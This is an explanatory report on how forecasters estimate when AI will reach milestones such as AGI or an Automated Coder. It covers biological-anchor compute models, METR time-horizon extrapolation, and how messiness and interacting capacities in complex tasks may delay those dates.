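# How forecasters estimate AI timelines, and what task complexity does to their estimates

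## What is an AI timeline, and what does "task complexity" mean in one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability, such as doing all the work of a human researcher. Forecasters base timelines on growth in computing power, the length of the tasks that AI can finish, expert judgement and the record of comparable past events. People use them to decide how soon to prepare for powerful AI, and which long projects will still produce benefits before it arrives. A complete timeline specifies a milestone and gives the probability that AI will reach it by each date, although journalists, and often the forecasters themselves, shorten this probability distribution to a single year.

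### Median and spread

Anna, an invented forecaster writing at the end of 2026, sees a 10% chance that AI will reach her milestone by 2029, a 50% chance by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2080. Her median is 2036, which means she thinks an earlier and a later arrival equally likely. Her 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2080, leaving one chance in five that the true date lies outside it, including the possibility that AI never reaches the milestone. The interval is lopsided, with seven years before the median and forty-four after it. Published timelines are usually lopsided in the same direction, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but a missing breakthrough could delay it for decades. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the main forecasting models of the early 2020s, interpreted the very long tails in some of them as futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has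 yet foreseen.

Now suppose that a second forecaster, Ben, has the same median as Anna but a 10% year of 2033 and a 90% year of 2041. The two would appear to agree in a headline, but their forecasts differ greatly for someone deciding whether to start a research programme that won't produce results until 2045. Ben gives less than a 10% chance that the programme will finish in time, while Anna gives between 10% and 50%.

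The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case with a real forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had published a distribution, which he has since shortened, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord complains that almost anyone who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five", and that most people think they may start complaining if nothing has happened by the named year. The scenario's title made that mistake more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, although his median had already moved to 2028.

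A forecast's spread can change a great deal while its median changes little. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland adjusted the output of the group's quantitative model by judgement, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. This moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% year from 2062 to 2085.

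### Milestones

A date means little until the forecaster states what is supposed to arrive. Five milestones recur in the literature.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches humans across essentially all cognitive work; the exact wording differs between forecasters |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
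| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could take over every occupation completely |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its use of AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would choose the AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI |

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, compares two common definitions. OpenAI's requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's requires AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a system could meet the first without meeting the second. Even under a single definition, people disagree about whether a given system qualifies. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an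 Anthropic model of late 2025, met OpenAI's definition. Cotra replied that it could not yet do some useful things people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term and instead forecasts narrower milestones, such as AC and SAR. HLMI and FAOL come from surveys of AI researchers.

The job of a software engineer at a leading AI company shows how far apart these milestones can be. She writes code, monitors long training runs, interprets colleagues' vague requests, gets up at night when a service fails and sometimes argues that the team should drop a project. AI already does some of these tasks far better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved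 writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

The company could pass the AC test while she was still better than the AI at several of these tasks. The test compares all the engineers working without AI against the AI working without engineers, so the AI can make up for weaknesses with speed and volume. HLMI requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so a single task that she or a plumber still does better or more cheaply is enough to rule it out. FAOL is about whole occupations, such as hers. In a 2023 survey, the median answers for HLMI and FAOL were almost seventy years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks. SAR depends on AI doing the work of researchers, who decide which experiments are worth running. Forecasters call that skill research taste, and AI might automate all the company's coding without acquiring it.

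So, in an invented example, Anna can forecast AC in 2029, SAR in 2032, AGI in 2036, HLMI in 2050 and FAOL in 2070 without contradicting herself. If someone quoted 2029 and 2070 without their milestones, the two dates would seem to come from people who strongly disagree.

Some forecasters estimate when AI will have a particular effect on the world, rather than when it will gain a particular ability. Ord forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists other endpoints people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the moment when humans drop out of AI research and the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Such dates depend on when an ability appears and on what companies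 and governments do with it.

### Conditional forecasts

Many timelines depend on a stated assumption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To estimate what will actually happen, a reader also has to consider how likely the assumption is to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, which is below even odds, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. If a slowdown happened and SAR didn't arrive in 2027, that wouldn't refute the original forecast, because its condition would not have been met.

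Other conditions are facts the forecaster already knows. Tom Davidson's model, one of those in the Epoch AI review, estimates the chance of transformative AI by 2036 given that it had not appeared by 2020. Each year that passes without the milestone adds a condition of this kind, but changes the forecast only a little. If 2029 ends without Anna's milestone, she removes the 10% she had placed on the years up to then and rescales the rest. Her new median is the year at which her old distribution reached 55%, because (55 − 10) / 90 = 50%, and that year is only a little later than 2036. Ben had put less than 10% on those years, so he has even less to revise.

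### Three senses of task complexity

Milestones such as HLMI and SAR concern demanding work, and "demanding" can mean at least three things.

The first is length, meaning how long a skilled person would need to do the task. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the evaluation organisation METR timed professionals on tasks such as picking out a shell script in a list of files (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (8 hours). METR uses such timings to calculate an AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Length is easy to graph, but it depends on who is timed. On a set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

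The second sense is messiness, the degree to which a task lacks clear goals, clear feedback and a stable setting. Kwa and colleagues scored most of their longer tasks on 16 such factors, including whether the task was novel, resources were limited or the environment changed during the task.

The third is the number of interacting capacities that the work requires. A capacity here is a distinct ability, such as memory, planning, perception or learning on the job. Capacities interact when using one depends on the results of another, so a worker who has each of them separately may still fail at the whole task.

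Organising a clinical trial is complex in all three senses. If it takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, from the first draft of the protocol to the final analysis, that is about 60 months of one person's labour, using METR's figure of 167 working hours per month. Converting an enormous body of old software into a new programming language might also take 10,000 hours, but the programmer can run a test after every change and know within minutes whether it worked.

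The trial's organisers have no such test. They have to decide what will count as success, perhaps longer survival or fewer days in hospital, and they learn years later whether they chose well. Meanwhile, a hospital withdraws, patients enrol at half the expected rate and a competing drug wins approval. All of this makes the task messy, but a task can be messy without taking 10,000 hours. A committee that meets for one afternoon to decide whether an ambiguous run of side effects should stop the trial has a short but very messy task.

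The capacities a trial requires become apparent when something has to change. To speed up enrolment, the organisers consider admitting older patients. Somebody must notice that the age limit is holding enrolment back, remember why the protocol excluded those patients, recalculate how many participants the trial needs, judge whether the hospitals can cope, and persuade an ethics board. Each of these steps affects the others. An AI that was superb at the statistics but poor at noticing which hospital under-reports side effects would still run a flawed trial. Messiness and the number of capacities often rise together, but they are separate properties. A fast strategy game with an exact score requires perception, memory and planning at once, but it isn't messy, because the score shows who has won.

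### One number for all three

Most of the influential recent forecasts reduce progress to one quantity, such as a time horizon or an amount of computing power, and extend its trend to the level they assume a milestone requires. The rest of this report is about whether such forecasts miss complexity in the second and third senses, and so give dates that are too early.

One number is arguably enough to measure task complexity. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, roughly what one would expect if a single scale of difficulty explained the results. They also found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If that pattern holds generally, messiness delays a milestone by a fairly constant interval, and a forecaster can allow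 for it by requiring a longer time horizon. The evidence is limited, however, because every task in the study could be scored automatically, so even the messy ones were tidy compared with a clinical trial.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the need for mechanical scoring makes tests favour well-defined tasks over the messy work of real jobs. METR has begun to add messier tasks. One of them helped draw press attention to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In that task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The staff considered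 none of the designs useful, while gains on coding continued.

Forecasters who rely on time horizons acknowledge part of this problem. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough to automate coding, or whether it would take a horizon of a hundred years. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they began using other measures alongside time horizons. Their doubt is about how to get from a measured horizon to the milestone, which is the step where messiness and interacting capacities would cause errors. If AI improves on all three kinds of complexity together, forecasters only need to choose the right threshold. But if it improves much faster on length than on the other two, the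 milestone can come years late even if the horizon trend continues exactly as predicted.

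## How are timelines estimated from computing power?

Forecasters were using computing power to estimate AI timelines long before anyone measured time horizons. They estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, project how much developers will be able to afford in each future year, and find the first year in which developers can afford enough. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

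Supply depends on the price of hardware, how much developers will spend, and their algorithms. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters combine these factors into effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer that uses twice as much hardware as last year, with algorithms that need half as many operations for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

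In a 2022 guide to the best-known model of this kind, Epoch AI gives several reasons for treating computation as the main constraint. Many of the algorithms behind modern AI had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers could run them on far larger computers. The computation used for the largest models had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown by a factor of 44 since 2012. Performance also rose in a regular way as models grew. Finally, computation is easier to measure than ideas.

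### Early brain estimates

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so forecasters have used it to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain's power at about 10^16 operations per second in 1999. He combined that figure with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and arrived at 2029 (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). At about the same time, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also predicted the late 2020s.

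The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), calls the method's track record surprisingly good. That is generous to Moravec, whose first predicted date passed without human-level AI. Kurzweil's date hasn't come yet. To their credit, both expected human-level AI within a few decades and named computing power as the driver.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all asked when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a brain. A computer that fast could run a brain-sized network, but the network would be of little use until someone trained it, and training takes vastly more computation than running the network for a second.

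### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the computation needed for training. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined by its effect: many copies of the trained model would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main formula for the requirement is

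training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words. Cotra's central estimate of F was 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat cruder than the brain's. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. She put it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K and α are constants used to calculate how much practice a model needs from its number of parameters. Larger models need more.

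H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that answers customer-service calls probably has a short horizon, because learning to write sensible English is likely to be a significant part of its training, and a few words are enough to tell that a sentence is bad. Cotra thought short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work. A transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, in which case its horizon could also be years. She considered horizons from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

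Unlike METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model, Cotra's H measures how long a model in training must wait for useful feedback.

In the middle of Cotra's short range, H is about 30 subjective seconds. Her total of about 10^32 FLOP then implies about 3 × 10^14 rounds of practice, since 10^16 × 30 × (3 × 10^14) is roughly 10^32. Epoch AI's guide lists the central size and weight of each anchor.

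| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like computation, H up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
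| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | Every anchor is much too low | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as an enormous search that found the human brain. Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor is 10^13 times lower. She gave it little weight, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and partly because such a low requirement would mean that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, was quite likely to have been transformative already.

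Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on computation would rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The estimates for single anchors run from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, and Epoch AI later criticised the model for its many free variables and broad range. The weighting mattered less than that range might suggest, though. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the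 brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

### A worked example

Suppose that training human-level AI takes 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 10^11. If it grows tenfold a year, it reaches the required level in 2031. If the requirement is 1,000 times larger, at 10^37 FLOP, that takes three more years, until 2034.

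For any other steady growth rate, the wait in years is log(requirement ÷ present supply) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

| Growth in effective compute from 2020 | Year supply reaches 10^34 | Year supply reaches 10^37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 2031 | 2034 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 2040 | 2045 |
| 10-fold a year until 2030, then 1.5-fold | 2036 | 2053 |

While growth is fast, even a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only a few years. In the last row, the same error moves it by 17 years, because the larger requirement is met only after growth has slowed. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance of such a slowdown in the near future, as developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy.

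### Automating research task by task

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development. Tom Davidson added that effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which is separate from his base-rate model. He forecast AGI, defined as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), allows for either a single system or many systems that together cover the tasks.

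Davidson keeps a brain-based estimate of the computation needed for full automation. He then divides AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks and estimates how much greater effective compute must be to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks, which adds to the labour available for research. Davidson uses an economic growth equation to estimate how much that labour, together with the computation available for experiments, improves algorithms. Better algorithms multiply what the hardware can do, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

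For example, if the gap between 20% and 100% is four powers of ten, developers cross it in four years at a steady tenfold a year. If automation raises growth to a hundredfold a year once they have covered two of the four, they cross it in three years.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI around 2040. Epoch AI's GATE model has the same basic structure and predicts 2034 with its median settings. The AI Futures Model also simulates automated research, but its requirement is based on trends in test results instead of on the brain.

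### One requirement for every capacity

None of these models has a separate input for memory, planning or learning on the job. A forecaster who thinks AI lacks one of these usually accounts for it by raising the amount of computation required. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 forum post announcing her model, defended this flexibility. He argued that someone who believes data is the real bottleneck can still use the framework by raising the computation requirement a lot and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection.

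There is a good argument for using a single figure. The brain already combines every human capacity, so a comparison with the whole brain includes them all without anyone having to list them. Erdil relies on this when he argues that about 10^15 operations per second, 10^24 FLOP of training, a human lifetime's worth of data and a sufficiently good learning algorithm are enough for any cognitive task that people can do. Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm.

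The weakness of this method is that more computing power may not reduce some obstacles. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who defends Cotra's approach, concedes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that developers must give the AI a huge number of tries at the key task, which may be prohibitively difficult. Nobody can organise a million clinical trials so that an AI can practise, and a faster computer doesn't make patients respond sooner. A longer horizon in Cotra's formula increases the computation needed for each try, but the formula still assumes that the tries are possible.

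The horizon of such a task is also hard to determine, since organising a trial combines skills that people learn in minutes with others that take years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that horizon length can't in practice be used to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require. Horizon length is difficult to measure accurately, and developers can save computation by training models on easier material first.

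At the worked example's tenfold annual growth, the missing capacities would have to multiply the computing requirement by 10^30 to delay the date by 30 years. That would raise the requirement from 10^34 FLOP to 10^64, far above even the 10^52 at the top of Cotra's evolution anchor. Anyone who argues within this framework that complexity adds decades must therefore also expect growth to slow sharply, or hold that at least one capacity depends on something that more computation won't supply.

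### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected this whole approach, although he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that the number of operations in a brain or in evolutionary history is of little use for predicting when people will build AI, because they could build it very differently. The computing power required depends on the method, and a new method can change it drastically. Alexander compares this to flight: people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and no steady trend in efficiency would have captured that change.

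Yudkowsky also thought such estimates always put AGI comfortably far in the future. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's earlier essay on the dispute, paraphrases him as saying that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Cotra's side replied that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years, so the date wasn't receding. The older forecasts give Yudkowsky some support. Kurzweil's date was 30 years away when he announced it, as Cotra's was, and Moravec's moved from 22 years away to 41.

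Karnofsky's defence of the model is more modest. He agrees that it leaves out important factors and that transformative AI almost certainly won't arrive through one giant training run, but he uses it to decide which probabilities are hard to defend. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford absurdly large training runs by 2060 and would have had 40 years to solve other problems, so he found it hard to understand putting the probability of transformative AI by then below 25%. His own estimate was 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

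Erdil's rough calculation shows that the brain constrains the date only loosely. He assumes that finding a good enough algorithm takes between 10^30 FLOP, perhaps the amount of computation people have already used, and 10^45 FLOP, a ceiling for evolution's search. He treats each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If the total computation used rises 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

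Yudkowsky was right that the biological evidence fits a wide range of dates, and Karnofsky's bounds also proved too narrow at the early end. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who gave more than a 50% chance by 2036, which is now a common view among forecasters. But Yudkowsky also expected new methods to replace the current ones, and that has not happened. He had reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would invent something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically sound and that deep learning turned out to be the quicker route.

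### What the model got right and wrong

In 2026, Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with several years of data. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as she expected, and effective compute was still a sensible way to measure the improvement. Her projections of spending and hardware prices were close. But effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, much faster than the 3.6-fold growth that Alexander says both Cotra and Davidson projected. He took the measured figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data.

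The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's rate amounted to an improvement of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, or a factor of 3.0. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in powers of ten. Most of the rest came from training runs lasting longer each year, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had modelled.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Later research found that efficiency improves far faster on hard tasks, where much remains to be discovered, than on easy ones like this.

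She also deliberately slowed the 16-month rate, partly because of complexity. A transformative model might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control, so she expected the computing power needed to train one to fall more slowly than for a narrow task. Without any slowing, her rate would have been about 1.7-fold a year, still well short of the measured 3.0, so the adjustment explains a little under a third of the error in algorithms. It is harder to say whether the adjustment was a mistake in principle, because nobody has yet trained an agreed transformative model, and the measured rate, like hers, comes from less demanding systems.

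Two critics had come close to identifying the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs. He mainly meant Moore's law, but briefly noted that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single fixed values for important rates instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the date Alexander estimated as the median forecast in 2026.

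When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date of AGI moved from about 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 when he also changed the share of AI research that the systems of 2024 could already automate. Alexander says that serious forecasts now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. This is why most readers think a median in the 2050s is too late, although that date is still decades away and could prove right.

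The comparison tests the model's estimate of how much compute will be available. It leaves largely untested the estimate of how much is needed, which is where missing capacities would show up. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it would reach about 10^29 FLOP in 2026, exceeding the central estimate for the lifetime anchor. At that pace, developers would reach the short-horizon estimate around 2029 and the medium-horizon estimate around 2031.

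## How are timelines estimated from the length of tasks AI can finish?

A newer forecasting method starts from what existing AI systems can do. METR times people on a set of tasks, finds the task length at which an AI fails half the time, and plots that length against the AI's release date. Forecasters extend the trend line until it reaches the length they think a milestone requires. With brain-based methods, they instead have to guess how capable a given amount of computation will make an AI.

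### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps lasting up to 30 seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were research engineering problems of eight hours each. Professionals with about five years' experience spent a total of 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

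Each AI then attempted each task about eight times. On tasks with a continuous score, it had to match a human-level result to count as successful. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One can write it as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

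A 12-hour horizon on the resulting chart means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the AI can work for 12 hours, and the AI may finish the tasks much faster. People often misread the chart, as MIT Technology Review remarked in the report that Newsroom America relays.

The human timings are a weak point. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks, and the failures don't count towards a task's length. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. But if the timings are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

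### The series and its ceiling

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table combines those figures with the original estimate for GPT-2 and two later measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which repeats a report by The Decoder.

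| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
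| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are from before the correction.

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. METR's January figures give 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about 135 days for the first part of 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by that August if developers managed to greatly expand one kind of training, but that didn't happen. Half a year later, a horizon of 12 hours surprised people by being so long. Cotra, who now works at METR,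 wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts from January 2026 already felt much too conservative. When she made them, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The measured horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed.

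*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests why equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress. It analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the rapid growth in 2024, when the leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't explain the later growth from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling about every three and a half months, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes.

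The more serious problem is a shortage of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and by 2026 it had few that models usually failed. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of them. According to Metavert, five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. David Rein of METR told readers of the Claude Opus 4.6 result that staff "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

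METR has since turned to other tests. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including assessing a set of conceptual arguments and completing a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November Kinniment and colleagues updated the time-horizon plot with tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but exponential growth can continue with a longer doubling time, so this doesn't settle whether progress has slowed.

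### Extrapolating to a month or a year

The February 2026 figure of 12 hours is a convenient starting point, because it is the last estimate that isn't just a lower bound. The wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ 12 hours)

At METR's 167 hours a month, a work-year is about 2,000 hours.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
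|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 14.0 | October 2030 | April 2034 |

The doubling time in the original paper was seven months, and the paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. Most measurements since 2024 are close to four months. The choice between these two rates changes the dates more than errors in the starting point do. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, each date in the four-month column moves five months later. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, each date moves ten months earlier.

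The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster rate is probably temporary. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, accounted for little of developers' computing budget in 2024, so they could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The essay predicted a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. If doublings took four months until the end of 2026 and seven months afterwards, AI would reach work-year tasks in about September 2029, more than a year later than in the four-month column.

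### Which horizon would replace a worker?

A forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon is useful only if that horizon corresponds to something people care about. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. They also cited the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that if an AI could outperform most knowledgeable people at any task they were given a month to do, it would exceed human performance at writing large applications and founding start-ups. METR's tasks cover only software and research, so a one-month horizon on them is a weaker achievement than the one Ngo described.

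How much work a month-long task involves also depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same software issues, and AI performance on those issues matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio holds more widely, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours would take an employee who knows the code between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. A company deciding whether to dismiss its engineers would compare the AI with those employees. Measuring the required horizon in their time instead of a contractor's would push the forecast back by 9 to 17 months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

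Forecasters have to choose a threshold by judgement, and they revise it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings, which saves about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months and would save 11 months if doubling took seven.

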